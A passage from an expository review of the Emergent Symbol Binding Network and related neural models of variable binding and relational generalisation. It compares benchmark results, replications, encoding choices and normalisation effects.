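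Because the network works through the items one by one, the error has to travel back through as many as ten steps. Webb and colleagues note in their 2023 review that this weakens the signal, compared with a network that makes all its comparisons at once.

Much of what makes the network general is built in before training. Its designers chose to use two streams, store one pair per item, compare entities by inner product, and give the controller role vectors and confidence values but no entity vectors. Training sets the weights of the encoder and the controller, along with γ and β. These weights determine what the role vectors contain, how the network uses the gate, and how it gets from retrieved roles to an answer.

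In terms of the function `is_aba`, the designers supplied a way to store items under a name and a soft version of `==`. The network has to learn the names and what to do with the results of the comparisons. Webb and colleagues stress that they included no symbolic machinery, which is fair for the role vectors. But they also write that the capacity for indirection and variable-binding is "explicitly built into the ESBN", so the design is closer to what Marcus asked for than the word "emergent" suggests. They leave open whether the two streams must be strictly separate, and suggest that a penalty during training might encourage a softer separation.

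### Forerunners

The idea of keeping roles apart from entities is older than the ESBN, and so is the external memory. The **Neural Turing Machine**, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka introduced in 2014, also has a recurrent controller that reads from a memory by similarity. Its memory is a single table M of fixed size, however, and its controller receives the entity vectors directly. To write, it produces an erase vector e, an add vector a and a weight w(i) for each row:

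M(i) ← M(i) ⊙ [1 − w(i)e] + w(i)a

⊙ means multiplication element by element. The controller can overwrite any row and move from one row to its neighbours. The ESBN can only add rows, but it has far less to learn because it always writes to the next free row and searches with the current entity vector.

A Neural Turing Machine could in principle learn to keep roles and entities apart, but nothing in its design favours this, and it generalised poorly in the picture tasks when training used only five characters. Sinha and colleagues gave both networks the same method of reading by similarity and concluded that the structure of the memory was probably the decisive difference. This is plausible, although the two networks also differed in how they wrote to memory. A two-column memory alone would not be enough, since earlier networks such as the Differentiable Neural Dictionary already had one.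 Webb and colleagues consider it decisive that their controller has no access to the pictures except through the memory.

Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, proposed a way for the brain to use pointers. Their model represents small patches of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for working memory and control. Some patches hold words, and others hold the addresses of those patches. When the model receives "Bob ate steak", it might store "steak" in the third word patch and the address "patch 3" in a patch reserved for the patient, the thing acted on. If the experimenter later gives the model the role "patient", the patch for that role supplies the address, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, let through the word stored there, "steak".

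The model trained on 200 of the 1,000 sentences that ten words can form in three roles. In the hardest test, the patient was one of two words that had never filled that role in training. The version with pointers did well, while two versions without pointers and a simple recurrent network failed. Like the ESBN, the model represents a role separately from the word that fills it, so what it has learned about the role applies to any word.

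Kriete and colleagues' model differs from the ESBN in three main ways. Its input always stated each word's role, whereas the ESBN has to form its own roles. The modellers specified the form of the addresses in advance. The test words were already familiar from other positions, so the test covered known items in a new role, not new items. Kriete and colleagues acknowledge further limits, such as that the pointers cannot be nested to arbitrary depth, and suggest that people's imperfect ability to generalise may have similar causes.

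The two models also retrieve in opposite directions. Kriete's model uses a role to retrieve an entity, as when the bank writes to "The Treasurer". The ESBN uses an entity to retrieve a role, as if the bank looked up Maria's name to find out which post she holds. The first version of the ESBN could do both. Its controller could also produce a query, which the network compared with the stored role vectors to retrieve the matching entity vector. The retrieved vector still bypassed the controller and went to a decoder that drew the missing character.

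**Syntactic Attention**, by Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, applies the separation to the SCAN commands. One stream turns each word *j* into a meaning vector m<sub>j</sub> without regard to the other words. A second stream reads the whole command with a recurrent network and decides how much attention α<sub>ij</sub> each word should get when the model produces action *i*. The action then depends only on the weighted meanings:

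d<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> m<sub>j</sub>

In the test where "jump" was the word learned only on its own, the network's median accuracy over 25 training runs was 91.0 per cent and its mean 78.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the best earlier recurrent network. Accuracy fell when Russin and colleagues let information about word order into the meaning stream, but stayed high when they let the syntax stream influence the actions directly. They suspect that the network largely ignored this direct influence because the word meanings were easier to use.

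The division in this model is less strict than in the ESBN. The syntax stream has no external memory and receives the words themselves. It computes its vector for each word from the words on either side, so in "jump twice" the word "jump" does not affect its own vector but does affect the vector for "twice". A word that was rare in training can therefore still disrupt the stream's vectors for other words, which may be one reason for the large differences between training runs.

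*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) describes the model most similar in concept, a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. It moves through a network of places or relationships and predicts what it will encounter next. One code represents its position in the structure, another represents what it perceives there, and a memory binds the two. After training on many family trees, for example, it can learn that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, and then infer that Fran is Bob's niece without having seen that pair before.

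Like the ESBN, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine learns general structure slowly through backpropagation, forms bindings immediately, and can use a current perception to retrieve a structural code. But it stores bindings by strengthening connections between units that are active together, whereas the ESBN adds rows to a table. It also receives the relation behind each move, such as "north" or "uncle", and updates its position accordingly, while the ESBN receives only pictures and must compare them to work out how they are related.

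### A possible link to the hippocampus

Webb and colleagues see the ESBN's memory as closer to the hippocampus than to working memory, because the network never undoes a binding, whereas working memory has to release old bindings to make room for new ones. The hippocampus is thought to store episodes through rapid changes in its connections. In the 2023 review, Webb and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus might bind abstract structure, represented in the parietal cortex, to concrete things and people, represented in the temporal cortex.

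There is some evidence of this kind of binding for space. Whittington and colleagues analysed recordings of place cells and grid cells in rats and mice. Place cells, in the hippocampus, are active at particular locations, while grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, are active at regularly spaced ones. When the animals moved to different surroundings, the place cells shifted to new locations but kept part of their relation to the grid (correlations of 0.32 and 0.27 in the two datasets).

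The evidence for abstract rules is weaker. The review itself cites findings that damage to the hippocampus does not impair abstract reasoning, while damage to the prefrontal cortex often impairs it severely. These findings fit the proposal of Kriete and colleagues better, although the prefrontal cortex might be needed to represent the roles rather than bind them.

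## What the two-stream network learned and from how much data

Webb and colleagues compared the ESBN with six networks in which the part that learns the rule receives the entity vectors directly. Three read the pictures one at a time: a plain LSTM, the Neural Turing Machine, and Metalearned Neural Memory, whose memory is a small network with weights that change during a problem. The other three, a single-layer transformer, the Relation Network and PrediNet, process all the pictures of a problem together. The Relation Network runs every pair of entity vectors through the same small network, adds up the results and answers from the sum. PrediNet uses attention to pick out items and passes on the differences between their vectors. All seven networks had the same type of encoder, started from random weights and rescaled the entity vectors over each problem.

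### Accuracy on held-out characters

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the hardest setting of each task, averaged over ten training runs.

| Network | Same/different (*m* = 98) | Relational match-to-sample (*m* = 95) | Distribution-of-three (*m* = 95) | Identity rules (*m* = 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| **ESBN** | **100.0** | **95.0** | **99.7** | **99.2** |
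| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 52.3 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 61.5 |
| LSTM | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| PrediNet | 61.6 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| Relation Network | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |

Some of the rivals' scores look better than they are. In identity rules, most of them scored around 60 to 67 per cent, far above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. But a third of the problems follow AAA, and there the bottom row begins with two identical characters, so the answer is obvious without the top row. In the other two thirds, the answer is one of the two characters in the bottom row. A network that ignored the top row and guessed between those two would score

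1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

or 67 per cent, as high as the best rival. In distribution-of-three, a network could score 33 per cent just by avoiding the one option that is missing from the top row, and no rival did much better than that. At these settings, then, the rivals may not have applied either rule to the new characters at all.

In same/different, results varied widely between training runs. The transformer's average of 72.3 per cent has a standard error of 5.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 points across the ten runs. Some transformers therefore generalised much better than others from the same four problems.

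The competing networks did well when trained on more characters. On the same/different task, with five training characters and 40 problems, the transformer reached 100 per cent and the Relation Network 99.9. With 15 training characters (*m* = 85), every competing network except the Relation Network scored about 90 per cent or more on all four tasks, even though none of the test characters had appeared in training. Networks without separate streams can therefore apply a rule to unseen entities, but they need more variety in training.

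The Relation Network was an exception because it failed at distribution-of-three and identity rules even when training and test used the same characters, scoring 36 and 42 per cent. Webb and colleagues suggest that a network built to compare pairs has trouble with rules about three items. When they trained it on 100,000 problems instead of 10,000, its averages rose to 84 per cent or higher.

In their 2023 review, Webb and colleagues estimate that networks with an ordinary external memory need roughly ten times as much training data as the ESBN to learn relational tasks. The ratio was similar for the transformer on the same/different task, where it needed 40 problems and the ESBN needed 4. The ratio is harder to judge for the other tasks, because no training set falls between the few hundred distinct arrangements at *m* = 95 and the 10,000 problems at *m* = 85.

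The review also compares the ESBN's four examples to the roughly 20 or fewer that young children typically need for relational tasks. This comparison is weak because the network went through its four problems a hundred times and the children already had years of experience with objects.

### Training speed

The ESBN reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training problems within 100 to 200 updates of its weights. On three of the tasks, the other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands of updates. Every network learned the same/different task within a few hundred.

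Webb and colleagues measured these times at *m* = 0, with 32 problems per update, so the ESBN had trained on between 3,200 and 6,400 problems by the time it mastered a task. Most of the training sets contained 10,000 problems, which means it had learned the rule before finishing one pass through the set. It could not have done this by memorising answers, because nearly every problem was new to it.

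The speed makes sense because the controller has little to learn. Suppose the encoder gives every match one score and every mismatch another, and that no character appears in more than one pair. In relational match-to-sample, the controller can receive only four input sequences, since the source pair is either "same" or "different" and the matching target comes first or second. A network that receives the entity vectors has to learn that thousands of different-looking problems reduce to these four cases.

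### What the confidence values contribute

Removing the confidence values reduced accuracy on the same/different task to 50 per cent at every setting, including *m* = 0, because a single row in memory always returns the same role vector. Accuracy on the distribution-of-three and identity rules tasks was unaffected, at 99.8 and 99.2 per cent with 95 characters held out. These tasks only require finding the best match in memory, and the softmax weights are enough for that.

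Relational match-to-sample falls between these cases. Without confidence values the network learned much more slowly, but it still reached 96.0 per cent at *m* = 95, about the same as with them. It may have used the later pictures to detect whether the source pair matched. Any later picture is equally similar to two identical source pictures and so retrieves their role vectors in equal parts, whereas the parts will usually be unequal if the source pictures differ.

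The version that replaces the confidence values with one learned row in memory scored 100 per cent on same/different at every setting and learned match-to-sample as quickly as the original.

### What the role vectors encode

If the role vectors behave like symbols, they should stay the same whichever pictures they are bound to. Webb and colleagues examined this in a network trained on distribution-of-three with five characters. They plotted the role vectors along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the vectors varied most.

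The vectors written for the first three pictures formed three tight clusters. Those for training and held-out characters overlapped completely for the first two pictures and nearly coincided for the third. When one of the three characters appeared again later in the problem, the network retrieved a vector close to the one it had written at the first appearance, and the retrieved vectors were also much the same for training and held-out characters. Webb and colleagues interpret the three clusters as "first image", "second image" and "third image". The vectors for the fourth to ninth pictures were more scattered, which they attribute to the task. The network only has to find the top row again, so the later vectors only need to not interfere with that.

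This result follows partly from the design, because the first two role vectors are the same in every problem. The third can vary only with the confidence value from comparing the first two pictures, which never match in this task. The retrieved vectors are better evidence, because they would have been wrong if the encoder had confused the held-out characters with one another.

The analysis also covers only one task, and vectors that coincide in two dimensions may differ in the other 254. Daigavane and colleagues, the Google researchers who described the network for the ICLR Blog Track in 2022, partly addressed these limits. They retrained it on all four tasks with the published settings and five training characters, and plotted the role vectors along three principal components, which captured more than 90 per cent of the variation in each task. The vectors again seemed not to depend on the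 pictures. They call this a "qualitative validation" of the original claims, which is fair because they judged it from plots.

Neither group altered a role vector to see whether the answer changed. In the distribution-of-three and identity tasks, however, the network has little information to use besides the role vectors, because it solves both without confidence values.

### Tests by other groups

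In *VSA-based Positional Encoding Can Replace Recurrent Networks in Emergent Symbol Binding*, Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues reproduced the original results and found that dividing each inner product by the lengths of the two vectors (cosine similarity) raised accuracy on the match-to-sample task to 100 per cent. They then replaced the LSTM controller with a small feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier steps, and added a fixed vector to its input to mark the current position in the sequence. This version did as well as the original or better, with about 800,000 parameters instead of 1.9 million. Without the position vectors, it could not solve the identity rules task. These results fit the idea that the role vectors mainly record where in the sequence an item appeared.

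Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, confirmed that the ESBN generalises on the four picture tasks. They then tried it on Relational Games, a set of tasks in which a network sees the cells of a three-by-three grid one by one and decides whether the objects in them satisfy a relation. Training used one family of shapes and testing used two others. The ESBN did much worse here:

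| Relation, tested on new shapes (hexominoes) | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects are the same | 60.9 | 96.3 |
| The top object also occurs in the bottom row | 74.3 | 95.9 |
| Top and bottom rows follow the same pattern | 81.1 | 50.3 |
| The darker object is to the left of the other | 49.9 | 96.0 |

Chance is 50 per cent on all four. The ESBN was better only at comparing the patterns of two rows, the relation most like identity rules. It failed on "left of" because an inner product is the same in both directions, so it can't express which of two objects is darker. Its poor result on plain sameness is more surprising, because it scored perfectly on the original same/different task.

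Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, found one reason why the ESBN can have difficulty judging sameness. They trained it to judge whether two abstract shapes, each in its own image, were the same. When every shape was in the centre, the network learned the task in fewer than 20 passes through the training data and generalised perfectly to 13 other sets of shapes. When the shapes appeared at random positions, it could not learn the task at all. They also tested the successful networks on pairs of random noise images. The networks classified identical images as the same with near-certainty, but after a single pixel in one image was inverted, they classified the pair as different, again with near-certainty.

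The rescaling of entity vectors probably contributes to this sensitivity. With only two items, it turns any difference in a feature, however small, into a difference of nearly the same size. Puebla and Bowers found that the encoder's weights hardly changed during training and that nearly all the learning took place in the controller, so the encoder did not correct for this effect. The doctoral thesis *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023) had similarly described the ESBN as matching templates.

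Puebla and Bowers conclude that the ESBN exploits a shortcut in the original pictures and does not learn abstract rules. The claim about the shortcut is well supported. The network judges whether two images are identical, whereas people readily see that a star is the same star when it moves a little to the left. But it does not follow that the network learned no abstract rules in the other tasks. To solve identity rules, it has to work out the pattern in the top row and apply it to the bottom one, which takes more than knowing which pictures are identical. The network learned to do this and transferred it to new characters, although its notion of sameness is less flexible than a person's.

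### Learning to count

Researchers have also used the ESBN to model child development. In the "give N" task, an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of objects. Children usually learn to give one, then two, then three, with each step taking some time, but at around five many seem to grasp how counting works and can soon give any number they can count to.

Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*, used rewards to train networks on a version of this task. The objects were 1s in a list of 40 zeros and ones. The network picked them one at a time and then signalled that it was done, earning 5 points for exactly the right number and losing points for errors. A separate, pretrained module supplied a vector for each number up to 15, in order. The target rose from 1 to 10 as the network improved, and the researchers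 counted a number as learned when accuracy passed 66 per cent, a criterion borrowed from studies of children.

All 30 runs of the ESBN learned every number up to ten, after about 100,000 attempts at the task. The LSTM did so in 25 of 30 runs and the transformer in only 3, and both took about 450,000 attempts. Only the ESBN showed a jump like the children's, learning the first few numbers slowly and the rest in quick succession, with the turning point at 4.4 on average. It could also give 11 to 15 objects, which it had never practised, although it already had the vectors for those numbers from the counting module.

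Dulberg and colleagues attribute the result to indirection. The network binds the requested number to a role, roughly "the item at which to stop", and counts until the current number retrieves that role. This procedure works for any number in the sequence, so a network that has learned it for small numbers has little more to learn for large ones.

A simpler model had no external memory and received only the similarity between the current number and the requested one. It learned the task even better than the ESBN and was also better at giving 11 to 15 objects, but it showed no jump. The jump is therefore not a sign of general counting as such, and Dulberg and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the difficulty of learning to use the memory. They also note that the simpler model was tailored to the task, because its designers chose in advance which comparison mattered. The study is not an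 independent test, because two of its three authors also designed the ESBN.

### Whether variable binding is necessary

In 2020, Webb and colleagues found that a network with variable binding built in learned four rules from very few characters, while six networks without it did not. They called variable binding "a necessary component" of any system that abstracts and generalises as people do, but their comparison doesn't establish that. Another design without variable binding might succeed, and most of the six came close when given 15 characters instead of 5.

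The ESBN also differs from the networks it was compared with in several ways, so its success does not show which of them matters. Kerg and colleagues tested some of these differences separately. Generalisation became worse when they gave the part that produces the answer the entity vectors as well as the comparisons, and when they replaced the plain inner product, which favours identical items from the start, with a learned way of comparing vectors. But a network with neither an external memory nor a recurrent controller, which answers directly from the table of similarities, did at least as well as the ESBN. So if variable binding means writing roles and entities into a memory together, it was not necessary even for these tasks.

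The claim would mean little more than that a network must keep track of which item is where if "binding" were defined broadly enough to include a table of similarities. One could argue for that definition because each row and column of the table stands for a position, and the numbers depend on what fills it.

In their 2023 review, Webb and colleagues credit the isolation of the controller from the entity vectors, and accept that this does not require an external memory. It is still unclear how strict the isolation must be. In the counting study, the controller received the number vectors directly and could have relied on them, but it still generalised to larger numbers. Dulberg and colleagues suspect that the direct input came too early in each attempt to influence learning much, whereas the retrieved role arrived just before the network had to decide whether to stop.

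## How the encoding of entities decides whether a rule transfers

A network can compare entities only through the vectors that represent them. In the picture tasks, an encoder supplied those vectors. In experiments with syllables or abstract items, researchers choose the vectors, and a bad choice can rule out transfer before training begins.

### One unit per item

Suppose a network has to judge whether two syllables are the same, and each of four syllables has a one-hot vector:

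ga = (1, 0, 0, 0), li = (0, 1, 0, 0), wo = (0, 0, 1, 0), fe = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The network receives two vectors side by side, so it has eight input units. If it trains only on "ga" and "li", the four units for "wo" and "fe" stay at zero, so the weights from them keep their random starting values, as in Marcus's argument.

The table gives possible weights for one hidden unit that training has turned into a detector of difference.

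| | ga | li | wo | fe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if the syllable comes first | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Weight if the syllable comes second | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The hidden unit's input is the sum of two weights. "Ga ga" and "li li" both give 0, and "ga li" gives 2. "Li ga" gives −2, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. But "fe fe" gives 0.3 and "fe wo" only 0.1, so the unit responds more strongly to the matching pair. Other starting values would produce other errors, and more training on "ga" and "li" would not correct them.

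*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to units that stand for properties. A network trained on red squares and blue circles has useful weights for all four properties, so it may handle a blue square. If "triangle" has a unit of its own, the network has no useful weights for it. A unit that encodes height as a number is less prone to this problem, because it is active for every object.

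### Vectors that share dimensions

Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each item a vector of random numbers. With two numbers per syllable, the code might be:

ga = (0.5, −1.2), li = (−0.8, 0.3), wo = (1.1, 0.4), fe = (−0.3, −0.9)

Every syllable now uses the same input units, so training on "ga" and "li" adjusts all the weights that "wo" and "fe" will need. Geiger and colleagues also worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. The hidden layer subtracts each vector from the other and keeps only the positive results, and the output layer adds them up:

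D(a, b) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>|

For "wo wo" the sum is 0, and for "wo fe" it is 1.4 + 1.3 = 2.7. The network answers "same" if the sum is below a threshold. These weights would also work for one-hot vectors, but training on "ga" and "li" could never produce the weights needed for "wo" and "fe".

Encoding entities as random vectors helps a rule transfer because the vectors for new entities have the same dimensions and range of values as those seen in training. This makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it, since many wrong rules will also fit a small training set.

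One-hot vectors are harmless if they are multiplied by a fixed random matrix before reaching the part of the network that learns. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row, so this is equivalent to using random vectors, as Tong and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*. Language models also look up a row for each token, but training changes the rows. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that in transformers the vectors of tokens absent from training become nearly identical, so the models struggle to tell unseen variable names apart. This is probably because a model learning to predict the next token lowers the score of every wrong token. Tokens that never appear are always wrong, so their vectors are updated in much the same way.

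### Learning equality without built-in variables

Geiger and colleagues tested whether standard networks could learn equality from random vectors. The training and test items never overlapped.

| Task | Network | Training data | Result on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | One hidden layer | Upwards of 1,000 pairs | Nearly perfect |
| ABA sequences | LSTM | 380 sequences, tens of thousands of presentations | High accuracy |
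| Pairs of pairs | Two hidden layers | More than 20,000 problems | Best performance |
| Pairs of pairs, after training on single pairs | One small network used three times | No further problems | Above chance |
| The same | The same | Up to 2,000 further problems | Nearly perfect |

In the first experiment, half the pairs consisted of two identical items. The network received the correct answer for each pair and never saw the same pair twice. It performed above chance almost immediately but needed more than 1,000 pairs to become nearly perfect.

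The second experiment used only correct ABA sequences, which removes Marcus's objection that the feedback contains the rule. Twenty items can form 20 × 19 = 380 such sequences. An ordinary network of this kind chooses its next item from a fixed list and would never learn to choose one absent from training, so Geiger and colleagues had the LSTM output a vector and took the item with the nearest vector as its answer. Given a new item x, the LSTM had to produce any other item, then x again, then an end marker.

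The LSTM learned its training sequences quickly but took much longer to handle new items. The best version encoded each item as only two numbers. Twenty training items cover a plane fairly densely, so a new item would often lie among familiar ones. Interpolation may therefore explain some of this success.

The third task, which Premack had used with chimpanzees, presents two pairs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 problems, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000. Geiger and colleagues also took a network that had learned only single pairs and applied it three times: to the first pair, to the second pair, and to the two resulting hidden vectors. This network did better than chance without any practice on the two-pair task.

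This last result is easy to overstate because the researchers arranged the three steps themselves, so the network did not have to discover that the task has two levels. The network also had persistent trouble when neither pair matched, and the solution worked out by hand suggests why. A matching pair produces a hidden vector of zeros, so two matching pairs look identical at the second level. Two pairs that don't match usually produce different vectors, which the network has to learn to treat as the same.

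Geiger and colleagues also tried vectors that they had first trained to encode made-up properties, such as being blue. This made learning faster for single pairs and for pairs of pairs, but not for ABA sequences.

### How far this answers Marcus

The experiments show that a network can learn equality without built-in operations over variables. Geiger and colleagues accept the argument about untrained weights and attribute the earlier failures to encodings with a separate unit for each item or property.

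But Marcus wanted the relation to hold for any item, and Geiger and colleagues prove that their network can't quite achieve this. Because its output changes smoothly with its input, if it judges a vector to be the same as itself, it must also judge that vector to be the same as some slightly different one. Training can make this difference as small as one likes but can't remove it, unless a tie between "same" and "different" counts as "same". People also overlook tiny differences, so this matters more for the claim about mathematical identity than for the comparison with humans.

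A more practical objection is that the LSTM needed tens of thousands of presentations, while the infants heard 48 sentences. Geiger and colleagues suggest that perception and evolution in effect pretrain infants and animals. This is plausible, but it does not explain how they would learn to combine the pieces.

Tong and Pehlevan found that a plain network can learn from far fewer items if training changes its hidden layer enough. They gave random vectors to networks with one hidden layer and varied how far the hidden layer moved from its starting point, which they call the richness of learning. In the richest networks, the hidden units came to be of two types. One type applies the same weights to both vectors and responds to w · (a + b). The other applies opposite weights and responds to w · (a − b), which is zero whenever the vectors are identical. With *L* items in training, accuracy on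 new ones is approximately

1/2 + 1/2 Φ(√(2(*L*² − *L*) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The formula, which holds from three items upwards, gives 91 per cent for three items and 97 per cent for five. For two items the estimate is 75 per cent. Simulations matched the theory closely. When the hidden layer barely changed, the network needed many more items, and the number grew at worst with the square of the length of the vectors.

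How much data a plain network needs therefore depends partly on its training settings. The richest networks also learned to match random dot patterns in different cells of an image and transferred this to new patterns. The ESBN failed at a similar but less constrained task, in which shapes could appear anywhere instead of only in grid cells.

### Temporal context normalisation

For pictures, the encoder supplies vectors with shared dimensions from the start. They can still cause trouble if a new character's features fall outside the range that the network has learned to handle. Webb and colleagues reduce this risk with temporal context normalisation, which rescales each feature over the items of one problem. If z<sub>tj</sub> is feature *j* of item *t*, and there are *T* items, then

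μ<sub>j</sub> = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> z<sub>tj</sub>

σ<sub>j</sub> = √((1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> (z<sub>tj</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>)² + ε)

z′<sub>tj</sub> = a<sub>j</sub> (z<sub>tj</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>) / σ<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>

The first line gives the mean of the feature, and the second gives its spread. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are learned numbers that start at 1 and 0, respectively. The table applies the formula to a single feature of three items.

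| Pattern | Original values | Mean | Spread | Rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 10, 20, 10 | 13.3 | 4.7 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 |
| ABA | 110, 150, 110 | 123.3 | 18.9 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 |
| ABB | 10, 20, 20 | 16.7 | 4.7 | −1.41, 0.71, 0.71 |

The two ABA problems share no values, but the rescaling makes them identical, while ABB remains distinct. The rescaling removes the absolute values but keeps the pattern and the direction of the difference, so an ABA problem in which A is larger than B has the signs reversed.

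When only two items are normalised, both become 0 if they have the same value, and one becomes 1 and the other −1 if they differ by any appreciable amount. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) argues that this makes normalisation a confounder, because the encoding already contains the answer that the architecture is supposed to compute.

In the ESBN, two identical pictures have an inner product of 0 after normalisation, and each feature that differs lowers it by 1. If 100 of the 128 features differ, the inner product is −100. At the starting settings, the confidence value is therefore 0.5 for a match and practically 0 for a mismatch, whatever the characters are.

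The objection also applies to relational match-to-sample, where Webb and colleagues normalised each pair separately. This turns a "same" pair, but not a "different" pair, into two vectors of zeros, so the network only has to check whether the source is all zeros and find the target pair for which the answer is the same. Normalising each pair separately also gives the network information about which pictures belong together. The objection is weaker for distribution-of-three and identity rules, where normalisation covers all nine pictures and leaves no such simple cue.

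### The two-stream network without normalisation

Webb and colleagues also trained the ESBN without normalisation. With normalisation, the network had scored at least 95 per cent on all four tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without it.

| Task | *m* = 0 | *m* = 50 | *m* = 85 | *m* = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 86.4 | 69.4 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
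| Distribution-of-three | 100.0 | 97.4 | 92.4 | 62.0 |
| Identity rules | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 |

Separating the streams was not enough by itself on three of the four tasks. The clearest evidence comes from distribution-of-three, where the network learned the task perfectly with familiar characters but lost much of its accuracy on new ones when it had trained on only five characters.

The score on same/different has a different meaning, because the network was at chance even with familiar characters and so had not learned the task at all. Webb and colleagues say that some networks failed to converge without normalisation, even at a lower learning rate, and that longer training or other rates might have helped. They did not pursue this because normalisation worked so well. One probable cause of the failure is that the encoder's last layer produces no negative numbers. Two different pictures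 can then have a large positive inner product, and the confidence value will be close to 1 for both matches and mismatches.

The separate streams still made a large difference on the two tasks with nine pictures. Without normalisation and with five training characters, the ESBN scored 95.2 per cent on identity rules and 62.0 per cent on distribution-of-three, compared with 38.6 and 28.0 per cent for the best competing network. On same/different the order was reversed, with PrediNet at 90.0 per cent and the transformer at 73.7. PrediNet did better on this task without normalisation than with it, perhaps because it already works with differences between vectors.

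Normalisation seems to matter most when the new entities look unlike the old ones. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* used the Relational Games to test a network without normalisation that answers directly from a table of similarities. After training on shapes made of five squares, the network judged sameness with 98.8 per cent accuracy on shapes made of six squares, but only 72.4 per cent on striped patterns. When the task was to judge whether the top object also occurs in the bottom row, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 51.8 per cent. In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues), the same type of network with normalisation scored 90.4 and 88.7 per cent on the striped patterns in these two tasks. The studies differ in other respects too, so normalisation may not account for the whole gap.

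### Replacing the encoder

Convolutional layers are good at recognising shapes, so they might explain the ESBN's success. Webb and colleagues tested this by replacing its encoder with three fully connected layers, and then with a random projection, a single layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. They made the same changes to the transformer. All these networks used normalisation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the hardest setting of each task.

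| Network and encoder | Same/different | Relational match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN, convolutional | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| ESBN, fully connected | 100.0 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| ESBN, random projection | 100.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Transformer, convolutional | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Transformer, fully connected | 77.6 | 73.6 | 35.3 | 59.8 |
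| Transformer, random projection | 50.6 | 46.8 | 26.9 | 27.5 |

The ESBN did about as well with an untrained encoder, a random projection, as with the trained encoders. On two tasks, its score with the random projection was perfect and slightly higher than with either trained encoder. Training an encoder on five characters can make it too specialised in telling those five apart, a bias that a random projection doesn't have.

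The transformer fell to chance or close to it on every task. On identity rules, it scored only 47.8 per cent with the random projection even when the test characters were familiar, so its 27.5 per cent on new characters reflects trouble with learning the task as well as with transfer. The transformer appears to rely on the encoder for usable vectors, while the ESBN only needs to be able to compare them.

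The ESBN generalises to new characters because its fixed comparison works the same way for every pair of vectors and its controller learns how to use the results. Nothing the encoder learns about characters contributes to this. Kerg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with three networks that answer only from similarities, all of which worked with untrained encoders. For these tasks, an encoder needs to do little more than give different pictures different vectors, which a random encoder is very likely to do.

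The choice of comparison is harder to leave to training. Kerg and colleagues found that generalisation got worse with a learned comparison, which multiplied the two vectors by separate matrices before taking the inner product. Training could have recovered the plain inner product by making both matrices the identity matrix, but it did not.

All the encoders tried with the ESBN kept different characters apart, and all the networks used normalisation. Each character was a single image, so the encoder never had to recognise two different images as the same character. These tests are too narrow to support Webb and colleagues' inference that the ESBN can generalise to any set of entities, however they are encoded.

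Kerg and colleagues added features such as colour that had nothing to do with the rule, so the network had to treat two shapes as the same even if their colours differed. Networks with random encoders did poorly, because a random projection mixes colour and shape and cannot discard either. Networks with trained encoders also had difficulty, and often needed a strong penalty on their vectors to suppress the irrelevant features. An encoder that has learned to ignore colour in the training shapes must also ignore it in new shapes, and the fixed comparison does not help with this.

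## Networks that pass on only the relations between entities

The ESBN's controller receives the results of comparing entity vectors but never the vectors themselves. In their 2024 review, Webb and colleagues generalized this feature into a principle, the relational bottleneck. They define it as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from the part of a system that perceives things to the part that reasons about them. Transformers and networks much simpler than the ESBN can also be built on this principle.

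### What the bottleneck keeps and discards

The formal definition uses mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Suppose X is the input, Y is the right answer, and Z is what the network computes from X in order to predict Y. Z is sufficient if it keeps everything in X that bears on the answer:

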